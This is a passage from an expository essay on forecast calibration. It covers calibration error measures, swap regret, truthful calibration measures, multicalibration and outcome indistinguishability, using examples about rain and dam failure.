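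*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) describes a later proof by Sergiu Hart that uses the minimax theorem. If the forecaster knew the chance of rain the adversary had chosen for each day, it could round that chance to the nearest point on a grid and announce it. Its forecasts would then be calibrated, apart from rounding and luck. The minimax theorem implies that some randomised method does as well without knowing the chances.

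The argument also shows how quickly a forecaster can become calibrated. With m points on the grid, rounding can add about T/m to the total error over T days, and luck can add about √(mT). *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) explains that a grid of about T^(1/3) points balances the two best, which makes the total about T^(2/3). Over a million days, that is an ECE of about 0.01, ignoring constant factors. Dai and Fishelson have since lowered the exponent from 0.6667 to about 0.6629, and other researchers have proved that it can't go below 0.5438.

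This helps a forecaster who wants to be calibrated, but it makes calibration a poor way to find out what a forecaster knows. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a tester, Alice, who wants to pay an expert, Bob, only if he understands the process behind the data. If Bob knows that she will check his calibration, he can pass without knowing anything about the process, so Alice can predict the verdict before she sees any data. Failing would still be strong evidence that Bob doesn't understand the process, because someone who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass in the long run.

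An informed expert can also pass a calibration test while withholding some of what they know. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.1 on some days, 0.5 on equally many others, and 0.9 on the rest. An expert who knows each day's chance could say 0.3 on every day in the first two groups and 0.9 on the rest, and still be perfectly calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of random processes, the forecasts that pass are exactly those an expert could produce by blurring truthful forecasts in this way. At the extreme, a forecaster can announce the long-run average every day and still pass.

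Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that no ignorant expert can be sure of passing. But Bob must state in advance what he would forecast after every possible history, and an ordinary track record contains only the forecasts he actually made. Also, for any finite list of ways the data might arise, an ignorant Bob can still forecast in a way that makes him very likely to pass, whichever of them is true. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome, and examines whether informed forecasters would accept it and uninformed ones refuse.

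### Why people who act on forecasts want calibration

Calibration is more useful as a guarantee to users than as a test of knowledge. Suppose the operator decides each morning whether to lower the reservoir. The payoff is 1 for lowering it before heavy rain or leaving it alone before a dry day, and 0 otherwise. An operator who trusts the forecasts in the table leaves the reservoir alone at 0.2 and lowers it at 0.8. This is right on 60% of those days, while doing the opposite would have been right on only 40%. So the miscalibration doesn't reduce the operator's payoff in this decision.

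Now suppose that the operator can also lower the reservoir halfway, which is worth 0.79 whatever the weather. Leaving it alone appears to be worth 0.8 at a forecast of 0.2, and lowering it fully appears to be worth 0.8 at a forecast of 0.8. The operator therefore lowers it halfway only on the 20 days with a forecast of 0.5. On the other 80 days, the operator's choices are actually worth 0.6 on average, while lowering it halfway would have been worth 0.79.

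Swap regret is what a decision maker could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another. Here the operator could have replaced both "leave it" and "lower it fully" with "lower it halfway". That would have gained 0.19 on each of 80 days out of 100, so the swap regret is 0.152 per day.

Forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who acts on them at face value has any swap regret, whatever their options and payoffs. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 0.2, so the best action for a 20% chance of rain is also the best single action for those days. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, show the converse with a decision maker who picks a number and whose loss is its Brier score. If the forecasts are miscalibrated, this person could have lowered their average loss by replacing each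 forecast with the observed frequency for the days it was given. The reduction is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, which is 0.032 for the forecasts in the table.

In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) use this equivalence to define calibration decision loss, the largest swap regret, averaged over the record, that miscalibration could cause anyone whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For the table, this loss is 0.16. The operator's regret approaches that value as the payoff of the half measure approaches 0.8.

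Calibration decision loss is never more than twice the ECE and never less than its square. Both extremes are possible. If a forecaster always says 0.5 and it rains on 51% of days, the ECE is 0.01, but someone who bets on dry weather every day wins 49% of the time when they could have won 51%, a loss of 0.02. Gopalan and Hu consider forecasts spread evenly from 0.01 to 1, each too high by 0.01. The ECE is also 0.01, but the calibration decision loss is only about 0.0001. Someone who acts whenever the chance of rain exceeds 0.3 chooses wrongly only when the forecast is between 0.30 and 0.31. Such forecasts are rare, and on those days acting and not acting are almost equally good.

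The calibration decision loss can shrink faster than ECE because errors spread over many forecasts do little harm to any one user. Hu and Wu give a randomised method that keeps the expected loss to about (log T)/√T against any adversary, whereas no method can make ECE shrink faster than about 1/T^0.456. No method could do much better than theirs, because even fair coin tosses can cause a loss of about 1/√T.

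*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) provides a weaker guarantee. U-calibration error is the forecaster's largest shortfall, across all bounded proper scoring rules, relative to the best constant forecast chosen in hindsight. It is small exactly when everyone who acts on the forecasts does about as well as they could have done by taking the same action every time. The best possible total error grows as √T, without the logarithm. The paper also shows that doing well on one score, such as the Brier score, does not ensure this for every user.

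A forecaster can have no U-calibration error and still be badly calibrated. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster who says 0.25 before every dry day and 0.75 before every wet one. Everyone who follows these forecasts does at least as well as they would by using the average rate of rain. But suppose the operator's half measure were worth 0.8. It would look best every day, because no alternative would appear to be worth more than 0.75. The operator would then get 0.8 a day, but could get 1 by treating 0.25 as a sure sign of a dry day and 0.75 as a sure sign of a wet one.

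A bound on calibration decision loss is therefore the better guarantee for an operator who wants to act on an AI's probabilities without adjusting them. But the loss in dollars depends on the scale of the payoffs. If the worst outcome costs $1 billion more than the best, a loss of 0.001 is $1 million per decision.

### What a finite record can show

So far we have assumed that the tester knows the frequencies exactly. With a finite record, small changes in the forecasts can change the ECE a lot. Suppose an AI gives probability 0.5 to each of two claims, one true and one false. Its ECE is 0. If it instead gives 0.51 to the true claim and 0.49 to the false one, its forecasts are slightly more accurate, but its ECE jumps to 0.49 because each forecast is now compared with a single outcome.

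Testers often deal with this by sorting forecasts into bins, but the measured error then depends on the choice of bins. The error disappears with three equal bins, which put 0.49 and 0.51 together, and returns with two, which separate them.

The difficulty extends beyond ECE. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) want a measure that is both actionable, meaning it limits what users can lose by trusting the forecasts, and testable, meaning a tester can estimate it from a modest sample. They prove that no measure can be both if users act on the exact forecasts.

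Their example is a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated by construction. Each day the chance of rain is a random number between 1/3 and 2/3, and the forecaster announces it exactly. The user picks a number a and receives 1 − (a − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The user's best response to a forecast is to set a equal to it.

In any finite record, all the forecasts are different. With hindsight, the user could have replaced each forecast with the outcome of the one day on which it appeared and received the full payoff of 1 every day. The measured regret is therefore the average of (p − y)². Every p is at least 1/3 away from both 0 and 1, so this average is at least 1/9, however long the record. It is about 0.24 on average, even though the true swap regret is zero.

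If we treat the record as a complete population of days, the forecasts are miscalibrated and trusting them loses at least 1/9. An actionable measure must therefore be at least 1/9 on the record. But a testable measure must approach zero as the record grows, because the forecaster is in fact calibrated, so no measure can be both actionable and testable.

Bairaktari and colleagues address this by having the user round each forecast before acting. If the user rounds down to one decimal place, for example, forecasts of 0.41, 0.43 and 0.47 all count as 0.4, and the tester can compare 0.4 with many outcomes instead of one. The user is still protected against every possible swap, but only for decisions based on the rounded numbers.

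Finer bins reduce the rounding but leave fewer outcomes in each bin, which increases the effect of luck. With 1,000 forecasts and ten bins, each bin has about 100 outcomes. Luck then typically moves the observed frequency by about 0.05, while rounding moves a forecast by up to 0.1. The best bin width for ordinary binned ECE leaves an error of about 1/T^(1/3) for T forecasts.

Their own measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, does better in the long run. It rounds each forecast up or down to a grid at random so that the average stays the same. On a grid of tenths, for example, 0.43 becomes 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.5 with probability 0.3. It estimates the calibration decision loss of the rounded forecasts, ignoring gaps smaller than one grid step. It picks the grid on which the remaining loss is about as large as the step. If the result is α, a user who rounds in the same way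 has swap regret at most 4α.

Each of the main alternatives has a different drawback. Cutoff calibration error counts only losses that a user could avoid by reinterpreting the forecasts without changing their order. Smooth calibration error gives nearby forecasts, such as 0.49 and 0.51, nearly equal weight, but the limit it puts on users' losses depends on its square root.

| Measure | Whose losses it limits | Typical error for a calibrated forecaster after T outcomes |
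|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | Anyone who acts on the exact forecasts | Need not shrink |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | Anyone who blurs the forecasts before acting | 1/T^(1/4) |
| Binned ECE | Anyone who rounds before acting | 1/T^(1/3) |
| Cutoff calibration error | Anyone, but only for order-preserving changes | 1/√T |
| Soft-binned calibration decision loss | Anyone who rounds before acting | (log T)/√T |

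No measure that protects every user in this way can improve on 1/√T, so the soft-binned measure is close to the best possible. Its advantage over binned ECE may be small on a record of a few thousand forecasts because of the logarithm and the factor of 4. However, the soft-binned measure varied least from sample to sample in most of Bairaktari and colleagues' experiments.

Rounding works better for decisions that depend on middling probabilities than for decisions about the dam. On a grid of sixteenths, a 0.02 chance of flood is rounded to 0 about two times in three, and an operator who acted on that would treat the dam as perfectly safe. The guarantee still holds, but it covers only average payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, so it offers little protection to people living downstream.

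### Can a forecaster look better by misreporting?

Unlike proper scoring rules, most calibration measures can reward a forecaster for misreporting. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example in which a forecaster knows the true chance of rain every day. The chance is 0.5 for the first third of the period, then 0, then 1.

Suppose each third lasts 100 days and it rains on 56 of the first 100. An honest forecaster says 0.5 throughout the first third, 0 throughout the second and 1 throughout the last, and has an ECE of 0.02. A dishonest one keeps telling the operator 0.5 for the first 12 days of the dry spell, although it knows they will be dry. It has then said 0.5 on 112 days, and exactly half of them were wet, so its ECE is 0.

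Smooth calibration error has a similar weakness. When the weather is a series of fair coin tosses, honest forecasts of 0.5 leave a total error of about √T, but a forecaster can keep the total far smaller by shading its forecasts slightly to offset earlier luck. Coin tosses therefore could not prove that √T is unavoidable, which complicated the search for the best possible rate. Ji and Gu (2026) settled the question in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, using an adversary that penalizes such shading. GPT-6 Astra helped develop the proof.

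A measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can't lower its expected error by reporting different ones. A calibration measure should also be complete, meaning that a calibrated forecaster's error goes to zero as the number of forecasts grows, and sound, meaning that a miscalibrated forecaster's error does not. The Brier score is truthful, but it isn't a calibration measure because it isn't complete. A calibrated forecaster who gives every toss of a fair coin a probability of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

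In August 2026, Gokul and colleagues proved that no calibration measure for sequential forecasts can be complete, sound and exactly truthful. The simplest case is a measure that ignores the order of the days. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.5 on each of the first n days, and rain is certain on each of the next n. With probability 1 in 2ⁿ, the first n days are all dry. If the forecaster then honestly switches to 1, its record is n dry days at 0.5 and n wet days at 1, which looks badly miscalibrated. If it keeps saying 0.5, its record is n dry days and n wet days at 0.5, which looks perfect.

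For long enough records, a complete and sound measure must give the dishonest record a lower error. So a forecaster who lies only when the first n days are all dry does better in that case and no worse in any other. For measures that do depend on the order of days, the proof changes a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one, one entry at a time, and shows that at some step the forecaster gains by lying.

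This result matters less in practice than it may seem, because with n = 20 the opportunity arises only about once in a million records. Gokul and colleagues also construct complete and sound measures for which the possible gain from lying shrinks almost exponentially as the record gets longer. The dishonest forecaster in the 300-day example, by contrast, could expect to gain nearly every time. Testers should therefore worry more about using ECE than about lacking an exactly truthful measure.

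The conflict is sharper for measures that protect users. Qiao and Zhao (2025) prove in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that, under any complete measure that always limits users' regret, an honest forecaster's total error can grow in proportion to T while a dishonest one's grows only as √T. U-calibration also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty. Qiao and Zhao largely remove the problem by assuming a little random noise in the true probabilities and scoring random subsets of the forecasts. The noise assumption may be reasonable for weather, where a forecaster's information varies slightly from day to day.

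A tester can avoid the impossibility result by collecting all the forecasts before any outcomes are known, since the forecaster then can't adjust later forecasts in response to earlier outcomes. ECE is still untruthful in this setting. If the true chances vary between 1/3 and 2/3, an honest forecaster has an ECE of at least 1/3, while one who says 0.5 every time has an ECE close to zero. But Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, found a measure that is complete, sound and exactly truthful here. It splits the forecasts into two bins at a point between 0 and 1, totals forecast minus outcome within each bin, and adds the squares of the two totals. The error is the average of this sum over all splitting points, divided by T².

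The expected error has two parts. The first is the error the tester would measure if the forecasts could be compared with the true probabilities, and it is zero for an honest forecaster. The second comes from the randomness of the outcomes and does not depend on the forecasts, so honest forecasts always minimize the expected error.

The drawback is a weaker guarantee for users. This error can be as small as the square of the smooth calibration error, and the bound on users' losses is the square root of the smooth calibration error. Ignoring constant factors, a measured error of 0.0001 therefore allows a smooth calibration error of 0.01, which guarantees only that a user's loss is below about 0.1.

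## When do the three standards become one?

The three standards require that no bettor can make money from the probabilities, no rival forecaster can be more accurate, and no statistical test can tell the probabilities apart from the observed frequencies. If the bettor, the forecaster and the test use the same information and computing power, and many outcomes are available, probabilities that fail one standard also fail the other two.

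### A bettor who sees only the forecast

The simplest case is the forecaster of heavy rain whose expected calibration error (ECE) over 100 days was 0.16. It rained heavily on 16 of the 40 days with a forecast of 0.2, 24 of the 40 with 0.8, and 10 of the 20 with 0.5.

Suppose a bettor who knows nothing about the day except its forecast can buy or sell up to one ticket a day at the forecast price, and each ticket pays $1 if the event happens. Buying on the days with a forecast of 0.2 costs $8 and pays $16. Selling on the days with a forecast of 0.8 brings in $32 and costs $24 in payouts. The total profit is $16, or $0.16 a day, which equals the ECE.

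Gopalan and Hu prove that this is no coincidence. Let p be the forecast, y the outcome (1 or 0), and b(p) the number of tickets the bettor buys at that price, from −1 to 1. Then

ECE = the maximum, over all strategies b, of the average of b(p)(y − p).

Over the days with a given forecast, y − p averages to the observed frequency minus the forecast. The bettor does best by buying a full ticket when this gap is positive and selling one when it is negative, for an average profit equal to the size of the gap. Averaging this profit over all days gives the ECE. Unlike a Dutch book, this strategy can lose on any particular day.

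A statistical test can find the same gap. We can simulate each day's weather by tossing a coin that lands "rain" with the forecast probability. The test takes only one day's forecast and outcome, real or simulated, and accepts or rejects. A test that accepts rain after 0.2 and dry weather after 0.8 accepts 32 of the 100 real days, but an average of only 16 of 100 simulated days. The acceptance rates again differ by 0.16, and Gopalan and Hu show that no test of this kind can produce a difference larger than the ECE.

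A rival forecaster who sees only the forecasts can also exploit the errors, by replacing each forecast with the observed frequency. As before, this improves the average Brier score by 0.032. In general, if a bettor who buys s tickets makes an average profit of g, a rival who reports p + gs improves the average Brier score by at least g². Conversely, if a rival who reports q improves the average score by d, a bettor who buys q − p tickets makes an average profit of at least d/2. The same formula linked Dutch books to accuracy dominance, except that it now holds on average over many days instead of in every world.

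So the bettor can profit exactly when the rival can gain accuracy, but the two gains may differ a lot in size. A profit of 0.01 per ticket guarantees an accuracy gain of only 0.0001.

### Critics who also see the group

A forecaster who gives rain a 0.5 chance every day is calibrated if half the days are wet. But if it rains on 70% of spring days and 30% of autumn days, a bettor who knows the season can buy in spring, sell in autumn and make $0.20 a day on average. Forecasts are multicalibrated when no bettor can profit this way from any group in a chosen collection. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a medical predictor that is calibrated for patients in general but not for a small number with a particular medical history.

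A bettor who sees the group but can't adjust the stake to the forecast enforces a weaker standard, multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average forecast in each group match how often the event happens in that group. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) notes that a small multicalibration error guarantees small multiaccuracy and ordinary calibration errors, as long as one of the groups is the whole population.

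*Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) gives a matching result for rival forecasters. It characterises multicalibration by a condition similar to having no swap regret. If some rule in the chosen class has a lower squared error than the forecast across all the cases that received that forecast, the forecasts are not multicalibrated, and using the rule for those cases would improve them.

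### Many dams

Multicalibration can also produce coherence. Suppose an AI assesses 10,000 dams for one year and gives each a probability of 0.02 for failure by flood, 0.03 for failure by earthquake and 0.03 for either. During the year, floods destroy 200 dams and earthquakes destroy another 300, so 500 fail. A bettor who knows only which type of question the AI is answering can buy every ticket on "either" for $0.03 and make an average of $0.02 on each.

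The AI is calibrated within each type of question only if its average forecasts are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. These averages have to be coherent, because the 500 failures are the sum of the 200 and the 300. Observed frequencies from the same cases always obey the laws of probability, since each case is in exactly one world.

But only the averages have to be coherent. Suppose half the dams have a 0.01 risk of flood and a 0.02 risk of earthquake, and the other half have risks of 0.03 and 0.04. If the AI gives every dam a 0.02 risk of flood and a 0.03 risk of earthquake, but gives "either" 0.03 for the safer half and 0.07 for the rest, it is calibrated on all three types of question. Yet its three numbers break the addition law by 0.02 for every dam.

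We can fix this by grouping the dams according to all three of the AI's answers. Among dams with the same three answers, calibration makes each answer equal to a frequency, so the answers must add up. The bettor now sees all three prices before trading and can use the three-ticket Dutch book.

### Could the outcomes have come from the forecasts?

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) starts from statistical tests. In its example, a medical board audits a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives a patient's file and an outcome, which is either what really happened or a coin toss weighted by the program's forecast. The program passes if, for every test in a chosen class, the acceptance rates for real and simulated outcomes differ by at most ε.

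The standard gets stricter as the board gets more access to the program. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access and prove that, however complicated the real world is, some program of limited size can pass at each level. In the table, s is the size of a test, q is the number of times it may query the program, d is the number of bits in a patient's file, and c is a constant. At the last level, the size of the tests may grow as a fixed power of d plus the length of the program.

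| Level | What the board sees besides the file and outcome | Size of program that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | About s/ε² |
| Sample access | The forecast for that patient | About s/ε² |
| Oracle access | Forecasts for any patients it asks about | s × q^(c/ε²) |
| Code access | The program's code | d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

Indistinguishability with sample access is equivalent to multicalibration, and indistinguishability with no access is equivalent to multiaccuracy, for closely related classes of tests and groups. A group can be turned into a test that accepts whenever the patient belongs to the group, has a particular forecast and survives. If the program is miscalibrated for that group and forecast, the test will accept real and simulated outcomes at different rates. A test can be turned into groups by collecting the patients for whom it would accept "survived" and those for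 whom it would accept "died", then splitting both sets by forecast. If the program is calibrated on all these groups, the test will accept real and simulated outcomes at the same rate.

The translation is less exact for small groups. If a group contains 1% of patients, a forecasting error of 0.1 within it gives a test an advantage of only 0.001, so ruling out such errors in small groups requires a very small ε.

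The sizes in the table follow from the links between the critics. Whenever a test has an advantage greater than ε against a program's forecasts, a corresponding bettor makes at least ε per case, so adjusting the forecasts in the bettor's direction lowers the average Brier score by at least ε². The score starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so any starting program needs at most 1/ε² adjustments before no such test remains. Each adjustment adds a copy of a test to the program, for a total size of about s/ε².

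With oracle access, each test may query the program q times, so each adjustment may require q copies of the previous version. If q is 2 and there are 100 adjustments, the final program could contain about 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the original. Dwork and colleagues give evidence that such growth is sometimes unavoidable. If counting the groups of k mutual friends in a large network is as hard as it appears, there are cases where every test is fast but no program of comparable speed can pass them all. The board can use the program's answers to easy questions to check its answers to harder ones, and so force it to solve problems that the board could not solve alone.

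Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should be able to query a program, not just read its past forecasts. A dam operator can do this with an AI by requesting forecasts for dams that were not in the original sample.

Even so, a program can pass without finding the true probabilities. If half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no fast test can tell the two groups apart, a forecast of 0.5 for everyone passes. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that one could see this as an incorrect model whose error nobody can detect.

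### Forecasts that serve many users at once

Ordinary calibration guarantees that users can't gain by responding to the same forecasts differently, but they might still do better with a simple rule that ignores the forecasts. For example, an operator who lowers the reservoir every spring could do better than one who follows a calibrated forecast of 0.5 every day.

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) shows that multicalibration provides the missing guarantee. The benchmark is a class of rules, each of which maps the available information to an action. A forecaster is an omnipredictor if users with any loss function can do nearly as well as the best rule in the class for that loss function. Users only have to treat the forecast as the true probability and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The forecaster doesn't need to know anyone's loss function in advance.

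Their theorem quantifies "nearly" using the covariance between a rule's action and the outcome among cases with the same forecast. This covariance is zero if the action carries no further linear information about the outcome. If its average size is at most α for every rule in the class, then for any convex loss that changes by at most B when the action changes by one unit, a user who follows the forecasts does at most 2αB worse than the best rule.

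For the Brier score, the action is the forecast itself and B is 2, so no rule in the benchmark class can beat the forecaster by more than 4α. This is an accuracy standard for bounded reasoners that compares the forecaster only with rules in that class. For an operator who loses 1 from a false alarm and 10 from a missed flood, B is 10, and α = 0.001 limits the extra loss to 0.02 per decision. If a missed flood loses the operator 10,000, the limit is 20, which is useless because the operator could lower the reservoir every day and lose at most 1 each time.

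The original theorem fails for some costs that are not convex. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later version that covers them and needs only calibration and multiaccuracy. Its logic is easiest to follow by switching between real and simulated outcomes:

1. Replace the real outcomes with ones simulated from the forecasts. The cost to a user who follows the forecasts depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so if the forecasts are calibrated, the average cost stays the same.
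2. In the simulation the forecasts are the true probabilities, so following them costs no more than following any other rule.
3. Switch back to the real outcomes. If the forecasts are multiaccurate, the other rule's average cost also stays the same, so following the forecasts is still at least as good.

The last step requires multiaccuracy against a bettor who buys tickets in proportion to the rule's loss when the event happens minus its loss when it doesn't. The class of critics must therefore reflect users' losses as well as the rules they might follow.

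### Claims that need only calculation

So far the critics have been limited mainly by what they could see. Checking a claim such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" requires no further information, so the only limit is computing power.

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives the example of a friend who bets that the number on a passing car's licence plate, 7614829, is not prime. Someone who can check only that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 might estimate a 22% chance that it is prime, using the known frequency of primes among numbers of that size. (It is 271 × 28,099.)

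Kosoy considers questions drawn at random from a fixed distribution for each level of difficulty. A polynomial-time program is an optimal estimator if no other polynomial-time program's average Brier score is lower by more than a margin that shrinks as the difficulty grows. A closely related definition requires that no polynomial-time bettor can choose stakes that make an average profit above a limit, which also shrinks as the difficulty grows.

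The two definitions are nearly equivalent. If no efficient bettor can profit by more than about ε, then no efficient rival can gain more than about ε in accuracy. Conversely, under mild conditions, if no efficient rival can gain more than ε in accuracy, then no efficient bettor can profit by more than about √ε. The square root appears for the same reason as in the rain example, where a profit of g guarantees an accuracy gain of only g².

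Optimal estimators are also calibrated, provided enough questions receive similar forecasts. If a fraction a of the questions get forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8, the proportion of true answers among them falls within about √(ε/a) of that range. With ε = 0.0001 and a = 0.01, the proportion can miss the range by about 0.1.

Optimal estimators also approximately obey the addition law. If no efficient bettor can profit from a program's probabilities for two mutually exclusive claims, none can profit when their sum is used as the probability that either claim is true, because the profit on the sum equals the two profits added together. Kosoy also proves that any two optimal estimators for the same problem agree closely on average, so an optimal estimator for "either" must be close to the sum on most questions. Here all three standards follow from a single requirement on polynomial-time critics.

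Logical induction judges polynomial-time traders by whether their gains grow without limit, while Kosoy judges bettors by their average profit on random questions of a given difficulty.

An optimal estimator doesn't always exist. Every problem has one if the program may receive a short piece of advice for each difficulty level, but finding the advice could take enormous computing power or be impossible for any program. Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator also exists without advice if a fast program can generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. The estimator then tries many short programs on these examples and uses the most accurate. Kosoy also proves that some other problems have no optimal estimator without advice.

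### What the agreement requires

These average profits depend on outcomes, which can be slow to arrive. A tester who looks only at the dam AI's answers for "either" needs about 475 dam-years of data, such as 475 dams observed for one year each, before the gap between 0.03 and 0.05 is twice the typical effect of luck.

The number of cases a tester needs grows with the power of the critics. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) report in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that about log(N)/ε⁴ cases are enough to build a predictor that passes N tests that have no access to its forecasts. Going from a thousand tests to a million doubles this number, but halving ε multiplies it by 16. The researchers also replace log(N) with a measure of how flexibly the tests can sort cases, which works for some infinite classes of tests as well.

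Choosing the tests carefully can reduce the amount of data needed. A self-driving car that misjudges 1% of road scenes might be making all its mistakes on large obstructions. When there is too little data to eliminate every error, it makes sense to test mainly for the serious ones.

Some classes of critics are so powerful that no reasonable amount of data is enough to estimate their best profit. The bettor whose best profit equals the ECE may choose a separate stake for every exact forecast. As Gopalan and Hu explain, estimating that profit can take a sample proportional in size to the square root of the number of possible cases. If the bettor's stake may change by no more than the forecast does, the best profit is the smooth calibration error. With forecasts of 0.49 before a dry day and 0.51 before a wet one, the unrestricted bettor makes $0.49 a day, while the restricted one makes less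 than half a cent a day.

Computing time can be a greater obstacle than the amount of data needed. A collection of groups such as all linear functions of the data is infinite, and *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) notes that any reasonable finite approximation would be exponentially large. Gopalan and Kalai's method avoids checking every rule by using a learning program to search for one that is a successful critic. The program must find a rule that does slightly better than chance, say 51% correct, whenever some rule in the class does much better, say 70%. If no fast program can do that for a class, multicalibration over the class may be infeasible.

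The results for random cases also assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. An AI that was multicalibrated on concrete dams might not be on earth dams. The assumption is unnecessary over a long sequence of forecasts if the forecaster keeps adjusting as outcomes arrive. *Improved Bounds for Swap Multicalibration and Swap Omniprediction* (2025) gives an efficient method whose total squared multicalibration error over T forecasts grows as about T^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that averages 0.0001 per forecast over a million forecasts.

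Finally, the critics must be equally powerful. An AI that assigns probability 0.1 to every claim of the form "the nth digit of π is 7" will pass tests that can't calculate the digits, but it will lose every bet against a bettor who can.

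## Where do the three standards give different verdicts?

The three standards agree when their critics are equally well informed and there are plenty of outcomes. But a tester often has no outcomes yet, or has a record that mixes different kinds of questions. In either case, a forecaster can pass one standard and fail another.

Suppose again that in one year floods destroy 200 of 10,000 dams and earthquakes destroy another 300, and that these frequencies (0.02 for floods, 0.03 for earthquakes and 0.05 for both causes combined) are the true ones every year.

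### One number for every question

A forecaster that gives a probability of 0.0333 for all three questions about every dam makes 30,000 forecasts, of which 1,000 come true, so it is perfectly calibrated over the whole pool.

But its forecasts for flood and earthquake add up to 0.0667, twice its forecast for "either". A bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each cause and buys a third of a ticket on "either" makes a sure profit of 0.0111. Forecasts of 0.0222 for flood, 0.0222 for earthquake and 0.0444 for "either" would have a better Brier score in every world.

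The AI that says 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03 is worse calibrated than the one-number forecaster, although two of its three numbers are exactly right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups its forecasts of 0.03 for earthquake and "either", and 4% of those come true, so its ECE is 0.0067. Yet it is less exploitable and, on average, slightly more accurate.

The one-number forecaster passes only because the tester pools all three questions. If the tester sorts the forecasts by question, its ECE is 0.0111. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes the general point that calibration depends on which cases the tester includes. If the operator asked about "either" twice as often as about each cause, the forecast events would happen 3.75% of the time, so 0.0333 would no longer be calibrated, but the arbitrage profit would stay the same.

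To show that a calibrated forecaster can fail on part of the data, Matta and colleagues pick out the cases where the forecast event did not happen. This choice weakens their argument, because even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would fail on those cases. A fair test would group cases by something known before the outcome, such as the type of question.

### Coherent but ten times too high

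Credences of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 avoid both a sure loss and dominance, although they are ten times too high.

These credences escape dominance because they do well in the rare worlds where a dam fails. If a flood destroys the dam, their Brier score is 0.98, against 1.86 for the true frequencies (lower is better). A dominating alternative must be better in every world, so it doesn't matter that 95% of dams stand. That does affect the average score over all 10,000 dams, which is 0.40 for these credences and 0.10 for the true frequencies. The accuracy standard therefore gives different verdicts depending on whether it is used to test for dominance or to compare average scores on actual outcomes.

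A short record is enough to reveal an error this large. If dams fail independently, the chance that ten dams all survive the year is about 60%, but the forecaster puts it at about one in a thousand.

### Certain of a flood

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% is coherent, whatever events a tester asks about. The equivalent for dams is a dogmatist who assigns probability 1 to flood, 0 to earthquake and 1 to "either". If there is a flood, every trade at those prices breaks even and the dogmatist's Brier score is a perfect 0, so there is no Dutch book and no dominating alternative. Asking more questions won't reveal any incoherence, because all the dogmatist's answers describe the same world.

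Coherence also doesn't require the dogmatist to learn. As Schervish and colleagues note, it places no restrictions on forecasts conditional on an event with probability 0. The dogmatist gave probability 0 to the dam surviving the year, so if it does survive, the dogmatist can be just as certain of a flood next year. A logical inductor's early credences can be equally arbitrary.

Over the 10,000 dams, the dogmatist's ECE is 0.65. But a tester who checked only one dam, and saw a flood destroy it, would find the dogmatist perfectly calibrated and accurate.

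### A repair that spoils the right number

Moving credences of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03 to the nearest coherent ones, about 0.0133, 0.0233 and 0.0367, improves the total Brier score in every world. But it also makes the flood forecast a third too low, because the original 0.02 was right.

Suppose the operator needs only flood insurance and can buy $1 million of cover for $15,000. At a probability of 0.02, the expected payout is $20,000, so the operator buys the policy. After the repair, the expected payout appears to be only $13,300, so the operator turns the policy down and is $5,000 worse off on average.

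The repair also makes calibration worse, at least as measured by ECE. The gap for "either" shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0133, but the other two forecasts now have gaps of 0.0067 each, so the ECE rises from 0.0067 to 0.0089. The Brier score improves because the average squared gap falls. Since ECE is also the average profit of a bettor who knows the frequencies, the repair protects the AI from a sure loss but raises an informed bettor's average profit.

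The accuracy guarantee covers only total accuracy, so the weight given to each claim matters. Kelley (2020), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, notes that fixed weights can reflect that some claims are more important to know than others. If the flood claim counts a hundred times as much as each of the others, the nearest repair lowers the flood forecast only to 0.0199 and moves the other two by about 0.01 each.

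Those weights protect the flood forecast because it is important, so they would have protected it even if it had been the mistaken one.

### Two calibrated forecasters and one dam

Gopalan and Hu observe that two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain tomorrow, such as 60% and 30%. Each number is correct on average over a set of days, but the forecasters group the days differently. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right group the reference class problem.

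Suppose one forecaster sorts the 10,000 dams by age and another sorts them by material. Each forecasts the share of its group that fails from either cause.

| Dams (2,500 of each) | Share that fail | Forecast by age | Forecast by material |
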